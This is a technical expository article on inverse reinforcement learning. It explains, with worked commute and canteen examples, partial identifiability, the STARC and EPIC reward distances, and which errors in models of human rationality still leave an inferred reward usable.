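# Robustness of inverse reinforcement learning to misspecified models of human behavior

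## Inferring rewards from behavior, and how the model of the person can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step in an environment, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. The numbers are obvious for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) but not for most tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an older example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. IRL, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward from demonstrations instead.

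Economists independently arrived at almost the same problem. They estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions, using models called dynamic discrete choice models, and their formulas are closely related to those of inverse reinforcement learning. Both fields must assume how preferences produce behavior, because nobody can observe preferences directly. This assumption is always a simplification, and an error in it can lead to an error in the inferred reward.

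### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next situation, or state, depends only on the current one and the person's action. For example, a commuter, Ines, travels to work each morning by bicycle or by bus. The states are at home, at the office early, at the office late, and the rest of the day, where the example ends. The actions are cycling and taking the bus. The dynamics, written τ, are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. The bicycle always gets Ines to the office early. The bus gets her there early with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2.

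The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for going from state s to state s′ through action a. Cycling has a reward of −0.8 because there is a hill on the way, and the bus ride has a reward of 0. If Ines is early, she has breakfast with her colleagues, which is worth 10 to her. If she is late, she goes straight to her desk, which is worth 0. The discount factor γ shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a breakfast one step away is worth 9 to Ines while she is still at home. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

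What matters for a decision is the long-run value of an action, Q(s, a): the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = the average over s′, with probabilities τ(s′ | s, a), of R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to her in s′. For Ines, cycling has a long-run value of −0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.2. The bus has 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. Cycling is better by exactly 1.

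### The three standard models of the person

In the inverse problem, an observer sees the policy, usually knows τ and γ, and has to recover R. This requires a behavioral model, a function that takes a reward function and returns the policy of a person with that reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

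The oldest model of behavior is optimality, which assumes that the person only takes actions with the highest long-run value. Under this model, Ines would cycle every day, and a single bus ride would contradict it. The model is simple but too strict, since people make mistakes and have limited information.

Boltzmann rationality loosens this. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value:

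π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favors better actions. When β is near zero, the person chooses almost at random, and as β grows, their choices approach optimal. With β = 1, Ines cycles on 73% of mornings.

Under the maximal causal entropy model, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. The quantity to maximize is the expected value of

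Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ))),

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities (zero for a certain choice, largest for an even spread) and α is the weight of the bonus. The resulting policy again has the exponential form, with 1/α in the place of β and a "soft" long-run value in the place of Q:

Qsoft(s, a) = the average over s′ of R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′)/α).

A smoothed maximum replaces the maximum in the ordinary formula, and it is higher when several good actions are available. In Ines's case the two noisy models agree at α = 1, because she has only one real decision to make. They differ if arriving early gives her two equally good ways to spend the time, each worth 10. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of cycling stays at 73%. Under the smoothed-maximum model, the soft value of being early rises from 10 to 10 + log 2, about 10.7, and the probability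 of cycling rises to 75%. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) defend the smoothed-maximum model as a description of limited rationality, since someone who knows they slip up may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route on which one missed connection ruins the trip.

Behavior can also look noisy because the observer cannot see everything the person considers, such as rain or a heavy bag. In the economists' version, the person optimizes perfectly with these hidden considerations included. If these considerations behave like independent random shocks with a Gumbel distribution, the result is the same exponential formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets out the equivalence. The formula can therefore describe either a person who makes mistakes or one who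 acts on hidden considerations, and an observer cannot tell which from behavior that fits it.

Running the Boltzmann model backwards is easy in this example. Dividing the two action probabilities and taking the logarithm leaves

log(π(cycle) / π(bus)) = β (Q(cycle) − Q(bus)).

The left side is the log-odds of the choice. In a choice with no later consequences, long-run value is just reward. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time, the log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so β times the reward difference is also about 1. The difference could be 1 with a β of 1, or 0.5 with a β of 2, because the behavior determines only the product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact for entropy-maximizing behavior, where a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner supposes acts exactly like one with a rescaled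 reward.

To infer the worth of breakfast from the value difference, the observer also has to account for the dynamics and the discounting. Let x be the worth of breakfast, and suppose the observer already knows that the hill carries a penalty of 0.8. Cycling raises the chance of breakfast by 0.2, and breakfast is one step away, so the value difference is −0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × x, or −0.8 + 0.18x. Setting this equal to 1 gives x = 10, which is correct. The calculation used β, γ, τ and the exponential form of the noise, and an error in any of them would have changed the result.

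### Several rewards behind one behavior

Even with correct assumptions and unlimited data, the observer cannot completely determine the reward, because several reward functions produce the same behavior. This is called partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the extent of this ambiguity for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two ways of changing a reward matter most.

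Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs because each step adds what the next subtracts after discounting, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which does not depend on what the person does. For Ines, let Φ be 10 for being at the office early and 0 elsewhere. Breakfast now has a reward of 10 − 10 = 0, and each early arrival gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cycling still has a long-run value of 8.2 and the bus still has 7.2. A woman who loves breakfast with her colleagues and a woman who loves being early but does not care about breakfast therefore have different reward functions but commute identically. The terms cancel only when future rewards are discounted by the same factor as in the formula.

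Outcome redistribution (S′-redistribution in the papers) moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. It allows any change that keeps the action's expected reward fixed under the dynamics:

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′), with the sums over s′.

The bus ride had a reward of 0 whether the bus was on time or late. If the reward is instead −1 when the bus is on time and +4 when it is late, the average is still 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, so Ines behaves as before, even though these rewards imply that she enjoys late buses. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward without affecting her behavior. The bicycle is never late, so the observer cannot know how bad a late arrival by bicycle would be for her.

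Skalse and Abate prove that for both noisy models, the ambiguity consists only of these two changes and combinations of them. Assuming that the person acts optimally leaves the reward far more ambiguous. If the observer knows only that cycling is the best choice, breakfast could be worth any number above about 4.4. With no further restriction, even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with an optimal demonstrator, since every policy is then equally good. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives this as the simplest case of the problem.

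Another reward in the family is the logarithm of each action's observed probability. Cycling gets log 0.73, about −0.31, the bus gets about −1.31, and everything after the commute gets 0. Under the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1, this reward reproduces Ines's behavior exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the same construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability, whatever process produced the policy. A learner with an unrestricted choice of rewards can therefore fit behavior in one environment perfectly even when its model of the person is wrong, so the good fit is no evidence for the model.

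### Ambiguity, a wrong model, and too little data

Three different things can separate the inferred reward from the true one, and discussions of IRL often run them together.

Ambiguity is what remains when the model of the person is right. Ines really is Boltzmann-rational, the observer knows her β and her γ, and the observer still cannot tell a love of breakfast from a love of being early. Watching her for another year would not help. How much harm this does depends on the use of the reward. The rewards that the two noisy models leave open all rank policies in the same way, provided the dynamics and the discount factor stay as they were. (How close to the truth an inferred reward must be is a separate question.)

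Statistical error comes from having too little data, or from fitting functions too simple to represent the answer. Over ten mornings, Ines might easily cycle five times, or nine. The log-odds would then be 0 or 2.2, and the same calculation as before would put the value of breakfast at 4.4 or 16.7. After a thousand mornings, the estimate would usually fall between 9 and 11. Using a function class that is too simple, such as one where reward can depend only on travel time, causes similar errors, and the solution is to use a richer class.

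Behavioral misspecification is an error in the model of how a person's reward produces their behavior. In Skalse and Abate's formalization, a true process g turns the person's reward R into a policy g(R), which the observer sees. The observer assumes a process f and, with enough data, settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model is misspecified whenever f and g differ.

Suppose Ines wrongly believes that the bus is never late. She then values the bus at 9 and the bicycle at 8.2, so with β = 1 she cycles on only 31% of mornings. An observer who knows the real timetable, and assumes that she does too, finds log-odds of −0.8 and solves −0.8 + 0.18x = −0.8, where x is the value of breakfast. The solution is x = 0, although breakfast is worth 10 to Ines. She thinks both ways of traveling lead to breakfast, so her choice between them carries no information about how much she values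 it, and the observer mistakes this for indifference. Observing a thousand more mornings would only make the observer more confident in the wrong value.

### Early warnings and evidence

Some misspecification is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their actions would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. As evidence that the mismatch between models and human behavior is detectable, they cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices in imitation learning. The study used both synthetic and human demonstrations and concluded that the synthetic ones are a poor proxy for human data. This result does not show which assumption about people fails, or whether the failure would spoil an inferred reward. Psychology offers more specific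 candidates, including people's attitudes to risk and their tendency to discount hyperbolically, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards.

The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans raised this problem early, in a 2017 essay. They list three things an observer can misjudge: which actions the person could take, what the person knew, and what long-term plan the actions served. For example, if someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer who assumes the walker knew it was closed must find another motive, such as a fondness for walks. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, an observer could wrongly conclude that resetting passwords is the goal.

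Steinhardt and Evans's example about plans shows that predictive accuracy may not reveal such mistakes. A person spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if small flaws elsewhere in it bring it below 99%, a learner that selects for predictive accuracy will choose the wrong motive. Steinhardt and Evans grant that one could reasonably object that a person working toward a goal does the work differently from someone who enjoys it, so the true account would predict the details better. They respond with a precedent from language modeling, where models built on grammatical trees, which linguistic theory favored, had predicted the next word less well than models that ignored grammar.

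### Imitating people and finding out what they want

How much an error in the model of the person matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using it to make a machine behave like the demonstrator and using it to learn what the demonstrator wants.

A robot can imitate an expert well even if it infers the wrong reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns from an expert to drive quickly across a city. If it copies individual turns, it won't know what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. If it infers a reward for features of the route, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan new routes of the same kind. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of such features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. A policy's long-run value is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals.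 If the robot's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's whatever the weights are, so the robot doesn't need to find the true weights. It does need the right features, and the guarantee is only that it will do about as well as the expert.

This kind of imitation works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But misspecification can also harm imitation when circumstances change. In the example of the 99 dull days, the mistaken model predicts that the person will keep doing the dull work even after a shortcut to the goal appears.

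Economists mostly want the preferences themselves, because they try to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation. Past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do, so the researchers estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other taxes. If the estimated preferences are wrong, the forecasts will be too, and a good fit to behavior under the old tax is only limited evidence that the forecasts are right.

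The gap is widest when the purpose is to help someone. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if offered a treatment that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or is convinced he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well, including in many situations that never arise. An assistant built on that theory would offer him cigarettes. More data would not correct the theory, even data from unlimited hypothetical situations, because it predicts Bob's behavior accurately despite being wrong about his values. The argument holds only if Bob's values are something more than what he would choose, which a strict believer in revealed preference would deny. One remedy they discuss is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, though they considered turning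 this into a practical and safe algorithm an open problem.

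## When an inferred reward is close enough to optimize

An assistant that acts for someone chooses a policy using the inferred reward, but how well that policy serves the person depends on the true reward. Some errors in the inferred reward don't change the outcome. In Ines's commute, cycling is the better choice if breakfast is worth more than about 4.4. If an observer infers 16.7 instead of the true 10, the error is 6.7, but an assistant using this value still recommends the bicycle. If the observer infers 4, the error is smaller, at 6, but the assistant recommends the bus. A useful standard therefore has to compare what the two rewards imply about policies.

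### Same best policies, or same order of policies

Skalse and Abate use two standards for an inferred reward. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, so that J₁(π) > J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π′) for every pair of policies π and π′. Here J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected discounted rewards of policy π under the true and inferred rewards.

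The standards are equivalent for a single choice between two options, such as the commute, but they can differ when there is a third. Suppose Ines chooses soup, salad or pasta for lunch in the office canteen every day, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. Soup is worth 6 to her, salad 3 and pasta 0. An observer who infers 6, 0 and 3 wrongly ranks pasta above salad. This reward meets the weaker standard, because always choosing soup is still optimal, but it fails the stronger one.

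Policies can be random, so the policy order contains more than a ranking of dishes. Tossing a coin between soup and pasta is worth 3 per day on average, the same as salad. If the observer infers 6, 4 and 0, the dishes are in the right order, but salad now beats the coin toss, so the policy order has changed. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares this to expected utility theory, where preferences between lotteries determine a utility function except for an added constant and a positive factor.

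The weaker standard allows far more rewards, and Skalse and Abate describe all of them. Each state s can have any number ψ(s) as its new long-run value, provided that the reward plus the discounted ψ of the next state equals ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and is less than ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. In the canteen, rewards of 6 for soup, 5.99 for salad and −1,000 for pasta meet the standard. Such a reward is good enough for an optimizer that always finds the best policy. An optimizer that stops early, or compares only a few candidates, may have to choose between salad and pasta, and the weaker standard doesn't guarantee that the reward ranks those two correctly.

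### The changes that preserve the policy order

For the stronger standard, Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards have the same policy order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, outcome redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns the first into the second.

All three changes are harmless. Shaping lowers every policy's value by the same amount, redistribution leaves it unchanged, and multiplication by a positive number c multiplies it by c. Together they give

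J₂(π) = c · J₁(π) + k,

with c positive and k the same for all policies, so a policy that was better before is still better.

It is harder to show that no other change preserves the order of policies, but a geometric picture from Skalse and colleagues helps. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each possible step, with later steps given less weight according to the discount factor. J(π) is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is a linear function of the list. The lists for all policies form a solid shape with flat sides. In the canteen, it is a triangle whose corners are always soup, always salad and always pasta. If two linear functions put all the points of the shape in the same order, they must increase in the same direction along it. They can then differ only in steepness, which is the positive factor, and in components that are constant across the shape,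 which correspond to shaping and redistribution.

The theorem holds for a fixed dynamics and discount factor, so using a reward in a new environment requires stronger conditions. Where the person starts can change how a reward ranks policies, but not whether two rewards rank them the same way.

### Why ordinary distance fails

The theorem addresses only whether two rewards share a policy order. Inferred rewards will rarely match the true order exactly, so one also needs to measure how far off they are. The obvious candidate is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two rewards at each step.

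This measure can be large for rewards that rank policies identically and small for rewards that rank them in opposite order. Doubling Ines's lunch reward from (6, 3, 0) to (12, 6, 0) moves it a distance of 6.7, and multiplying it by 100 moves it 664, although neither change affects the order of any two policies. The reward (0.06, 0.03, 0) and its negative are only 0.13 apart, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Similar examples of both problems can be built from any reward that does not value all policies equally. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make this objection to the distance that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used in an earlier analysis of misspecified human models.

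### The STARC distance

STARC ("standardised reward comparison") is a family of distances between reward functions. They remove the harmless differences first, then measure what remains. Skalse and Abate use the following member as their standard.

The first step replaces each reward with the equivalent reward of least Euclidean length, where rewards are equivalent if they differ by shaping and redistribution. There is always exactly one such reward. In the canteen, each choice has a single outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute. The canteen also has only one state, so shaping adds the same constant to the reward for every choice. The shortest equivalent reward is therefore the original minus its average. The true reward (6, 3, 0) becomes (3, 0, −3), and the confused reward (6, 0, 3) becomes (3, −3, 0).

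The next step is to divide each result by its length, here √18 (about 4.24), so that scale no longer matters. This gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). If the smallest version is zero everywhere, it stays at zero.

The final step is to take half the Euclidean distance between the two results. Their difference is (0, 0.71, −0.71), which has length 1, so the STARC distance is 0.5. For two rewards of length 1, this step always gives the sine of half the angle between them. The angle here is 60 degrees.

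The distance runs from 0, when two rewards rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Any ordinary reward is 0.5 away from a trivial one, under which all policies are equally good. Two rewards at an angle of 60 degrees, as in the canteen, are also 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate write that rewards at right angles, which are unrelated, are about 0.5 apart and that almost all pairs of rewards lie near this value, but their own formula gives 0.71 for a right angle. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error, though an ordinary reward at that distance retains some information about the true one.

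In the commute example, an inferred breakfast value of 16.7 is at distance 0 from the truth. A value of exactly 4.44 makes the bicycle and the bus equally good, so its distance is 0.5. The value of 0 that the observer inferred when Ines was wrong about the timetable is at distance 1.

### What the distance says about losses

The justification for STARC is its connection to regret, the true reward lost by following the wrong reward. Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, and someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂. Skalse and colleagues proved that for every STARC distance d there is a constant U such that

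J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the loss, and the term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. They call a distance with this property sound. The core of the proof is that if two standardized rewards differ by at most e on every step, their values for any policy differ by at most e/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of e over infinitely many steps. Switching to a policy that is better under one reward can therefore lower the value under the other by at most 2e/(1 − γ).

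A sound distance can still be large when the error is harmless. STARC distances are also complete, which means that there is a second positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. Any other distance that is both sound and complete differs from STARC distances by at most constant factors.

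The canteen is small enough to work out the losses exactly. The true reward is (6, 3, 0), and losses are percentages of the difference in true reward between always soup and always pasta.

| Inferred reward (soup, salad, pasta) | STARC distance | Largest loss from any switch | Loss at the inferred optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 6, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| (6, 4, 0) | 0.09 | 17% | 0% |
| (6, 0, 3) | 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
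| (5, 5, 5) | 0.5 | 100% | anything from 0% to 100% |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0.71 | 100% | 50% |
| (0, 3, 6) | 1 | 100% | 100% |

When the distance is above zero, the largest loss, expressed as a fraction, is between one and two times the distance. However, the constants U and L depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not correspond to any fixed loss.

### The older EPIC distance

Before STARC, the most widely used distance between rewards was EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. The STARC paper, which Gleave co-authored, argues against EPIC. EPIC removes potential shaping from both rewards and then computes their correlation ρ over combinations of state, action and next state, including combinations that cannot occur. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Computing it doesn't require knowing the dynamics, but without them EPIC cannot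 remove outcome redistribution.

Because of this omission, EPIC can put two rewards close together even when they rank policies in opposite order. For example, suppose one reward favors Ines cycling and its negative favors her taking the bus. Adding −1,000 to both for an on-time bus and +4,000 for a late one is an outcome redistribution, so it changes no policy's value. But the added terms dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is almost 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment. EPIC's regret bound is relative to the Euclidean length of the reward, which is over 4,000 in this example. The best and worst policies differ in value by only 1, so the bound doesn't rule out the worst policy.

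EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that order policies identically. Suppose a reward is zero except for one action in one state, which earns 1 if it leads to a first outcome and 0.5 if it leads to a second. Swapping the two numbers never changes the policy order, whatever the dynamics, yet the EPIC distance between the two versions is above zero. This is a serious defect for inverse reinforcement learning, because the standard behavioral models predict the same behavior for rewards that differ only by redistribution. Skalse and Abate show that such rewards can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1, so measured by EPIC, the models would fail even when they described the person's behavior exactly.

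STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, which are often unknown, but Skalse and colleagues argue that some versions require only samples from the environment, which reinforcement learning needs anyway. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, they found a correlation with regret of 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. They measured regret only for optimal policies, so STARC's advantage does not depend on the stricter worst-case definition.

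Estimates in large environments are less precise. In a simulated robot arm, the same team compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself and estimated a distance of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. For the reward and its negative, the estimate was 1.71, and the true distance is 2. The estimates still put all the test rewards in the expected order. The team thinks the inflated values probably arise because the method adds up absolute differences, so sampling noise always increases the total.

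### Is the worst case too strict?

The third row of the table shows why someone might reject this standard. The inferred reward is at distance 0.5, and some switch loses 75% of what is at stake. But that switch is from a mixture of soup and salad to always choosing pasta, and an optimizer that finds the best policy would choose soup and lose nothing. A user with a good optimizer and a fixed environment may need only the weaker standard, or something close to it.

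The robustness results built on this distance are also strict because they require the inferred reward to be close to the true reward, whatever that reward is. A single contrived counterexample is therefore enough for a behavioral model to fail, even if the model works for most rewards people actually have.

The researchers largely accept both points. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret "fairly strong" and suggest that a weaker criterion could lead to more permissive distances. Skalse and Abate say the same of the guarantees. Many of their theorems hold for any choice of distance, and they leave finding a suitable weaker distance to future work.

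They also suggest restricting the set of rewards under consideration, for example to simple ones or to those that depend only on the state. This can remove the contrived counterexamples, and it also allows a probabilistic guarantee. If the true reward is at least 95% likely to be in the restricted set, the learner always picks from that set when it can, and the model is robust within it, then the inferred reward is at least 95% likely to be close to the true reward.

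The restriction has to be correct, though. If an observer assumes that breakfast is worth more than 5 to Ines, every value above 5 leads to the same policy order, so no estimation error within that range can affect the commute. But if breakfast is worth only 3 to her, the restriction guarantees that the assistant will recommend the wrong way to travel.

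## Which errors about rationality leave the inferred reward usable

An observer with the wrong model of a person can still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, or even the right ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly when this happens for each of the three standard models. If only the optimal policies have to be right, Boltzmann rationality tolerates a large class of errors. If the whole ranking has to be right, both noisy models tolerate only an error about how noisy the person is. The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard.

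### When a model tolerates an error

As before, a person with reward R behaves according to g(R), and an observer who assumes f infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Call two rewards equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under the stronger standard, the same policy order. For f to be robust to misspecification with g, the main requirement is that R′ and R are equivalent whenever f(R′) = g(R). Every reward the observer could infer is then good enough, whatever the person wants.

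The definition has three more conditions. First, the model f must be able to produce, for some reward, every policy that g produces. Otherwise the result depends on how a particular algorithm handles data that is impossible under the model. Second, f(R₁) = f(R₂) must hold only if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so that the model works when it is correct. Third, f and g must differ for at least one reward, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.

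Skalse and Abate also consider how f would perform if it were correct, to exclude cases where it succeeds only by luck. Suppose f predicts the same behavior for two rewards that rank policies very differently, but the real person happens never to behave that way. The observer then never sees the behavior it would misread. Skalse and Abate do not count this as robustness, because g would have to be carefully designed to avoid such behavior.

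### Altering the reward instead of the person

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing f with every possible g. A lemma makes this unnecessary. If f works when it is correct, then f tolerates g exactly when g differs from f and

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some function that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the real person always acts as the assumed person would act with a harmlessly altered reward.

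To prove this, suppose that f tolerates g, and take any reward R. The person's behavior is g(R). Since f can explain everything the person does, some reward R′ satisfies f(R′) = g(R), and by the guarantee, R′ is equivalent to R. Setting t(R) = R′ for each R defines the function t.

For the other direction, suppose that g(R) = f(t(R)) for such a t. Then f can explain whatever the person does, because it predicts the same behavior for the reward t(R). If the observer infers R′, then f(R′) = g(R) = f(t(R)). Because f works when it is correct, R′ is equivalent to t(R). Since t makes only harmless changes, t(R) is equivalent to R, so R′ is also equivalent to R, as the guarantee requires.

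One can therefore find what a model tolerates by listing the harmless changes to a reward and applying the model to each changed reward. If a harmless change such as doubling the reward alters f's output, then f tolerates a person who acts as though their reward were doubled. But f tolerates no misspecification if f(t(R)) = f(R) for every reward R and every harmless change t.

If a person whose behavior follows g would act the same way under two rewards that are not equivalent, no observer could tell from that behavior which reward the person has, so no assumed model f is robust to g.

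### What Boltzmann rationality tolerates

Suppose Ines chooses a drink every afternoon, and the choice has no later consequences. Coffee is worth 3 to her, tea 2 and juice 1. An observer infers her rewards by assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and taking the logarithms of her choice rates. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choice rates, so the inferred rewards below are shifted to average 2.

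| Coffee / tea / juice | Inferred rewards | Right best drink? | Right policy order? | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.5 / 24.5 / 9.0% | 3, 2, 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 86.7 / 11.7 / 1.6% | 4, 2, 0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 50 / 30 / 20% | 2.48, 1.96, 1.56 | yes | no | 0.03 |
| 50 / 10 / 40% | 2.61, 1.00, 2.39 | yes | no | 0.66 |
| 40 / 50 / 10% | 2.39, 2.61, 1.00 | no | no | 0.32 |

The top row shows what the observer's model predicts. In the next row, Ines has a β of 2, which only doubles the inferred differences between the drinks. With rates of 50/30/20%, the observer gets the order of the drinks right but their spacing wrong. Ines values a coin toss between coffee and juice the same as tea, but the observer ranks the coin toss slightly higher. With 50/10/40%, the observer swaps tea and juice, and with 40/50/10%, it picks the wrong favorite.

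In general, the Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies for exactly those people who, in every state, take every action sometimes and the actions with the highest long-run value most often.

Half of this follows from the lemma. A change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies does not change the best actions in each state. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the best actions most often, so anyone who acts like a Boltzmann-rational person with a reward changed in this way also takes the best actions under the true reward most often.

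For the other half, take any policy that gives every action some probability. The values Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β reproduce it under the Boltzmann formula, and the reward

R(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)

has exactly these long-run values. So there is always a reward that explains the policy, and its best actions are the ones the person takes most often. If these are also the truly best actions, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. The exponential formula plays no special role in this argument. The same result holds for any model that makes the best actions the most frequent and can produce every policy of this kind.

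The stronger standard allows far fewer errors. The only changes to the reward that preserve the policy order are potential shaping, outcome redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Of these, only multiplication changes Boltzmann-rational behavior, and multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as replacing β with cβ. A misspecified Boltzmann model therefore gives the right policy order if and only if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β.

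The person's actual β can depend on the reward in any way, so the person may be more careful when more is at stake overall. But β has to be the same in every state for the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly. Suppose Ines chooses between two lunches that differ in worth by 1, and later between two drinks that differ by 2. She chooses lunch carefully, with a β of 4, and the drink less carefully, with a β of 1. An observer who assumes a β of 1 throughout infers a difference of 4 for lunch and 2 for drinks. The observer still identifies the better lunch and the better drink, so the optimal policy is right. However, the inferred reward ranks a policy that gets only lunch right above one that gets only the drink right, when the drink is actually worth more to get right.

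### What the other two models tolerate

The maximal causal entropy model behaves similarly under the stronger standard. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on behavior as dividing the entropy weight α by c. The model gives the right policy order if and only if α is its only error. For the weaker standard, the lemma still describes which errors the model tolerates, but Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to state the result and did not make it a theorem.

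Even under the weaker standard, an observer who mistakes one noisy model for the other can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose Ines spends her Saturdays either at the lake, where her only option is a swim worth 10, or in town, where she chooses one of three activities, each worth 9.5. With γ = 0.9, the lake has a long-run value of 9 and the town 8.55, so the lake is better. If she maximizes reward plus entropy with α = 1, the soft value of going to town is 0.9 × (9.5 + log 3), or about 9.54, and she goes there on 63% of Saturdays. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that she prefers the town. The opposite mistake is also unsafe, because the two models can produce the same set of policies, and for any such pair, one mistake is safe only if the other is.

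Optimality fails for a different reason. An optimal person has no reason to favor one of several equally good actions, so Skalse and Abate let the observer use only the set of actions the person takes in each state. If Ines always drinks coffee, the observer cannot tell whether she prefers tea to juice. So even when the model is correct, it does not determine the policy order unless the environment has just one state and two actions.

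The optimality assumption determines the optimal policies when it is correct, provided the person takes every best action at least sometimes. But the actions taken are then exactly the best actions, so changing the reward without changing the best actions never affects the prediction, and by the lemma the model is not robust to any misspecification. If Ines chooses coffee, tea and juice at the Boltzmann rates of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0%, she takes all three, and the observer concludes that she likes them equally. An algorithm could avoid this by ignoring rare choices, but it would no longer be assuming optimality.

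In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate rank Boltzmann rationality as the most robust of the three models, followed by maximal causal entropy, when the inferred reward has to give the right optimal policies. When it has to order all policies correctly, these two noisy models are equally fragile.

### Why errors of scale are usually harmless

Both noisy models tolerate an error of scale, and many other models probably do too. Call a model continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the action probabilities. Suppose a continuous model's prediction does not depend on the reward's scale, so it predicts the same policy for R and cR for every positive c. As c shrinks toward zero, cR approaches the reward that is zero everywhere, so the predicted policy must approach the policy for that reward. Since the prediction is the same for every c, it must equal that policy. This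 holds for every R, so the model predicts the same behavior whatever the person wants.

The predictions of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on the scale of the reward for at least some rewards. Scale never affects the policy order, so if the model determines the policy order when it is correct, the lemma implies that this dependence gives rise to an error the model tolerates. In principle, the predictions could depend on scale only when rewards are close to zero, though Skalse and Abate consider this somewhat unnatural. The argument does not apply to optimality, because optimality is not continuous. When the reward for tea becomes even slightly higher than the reward for coffee, the predicted behavior jumps from always coffee to always tea.

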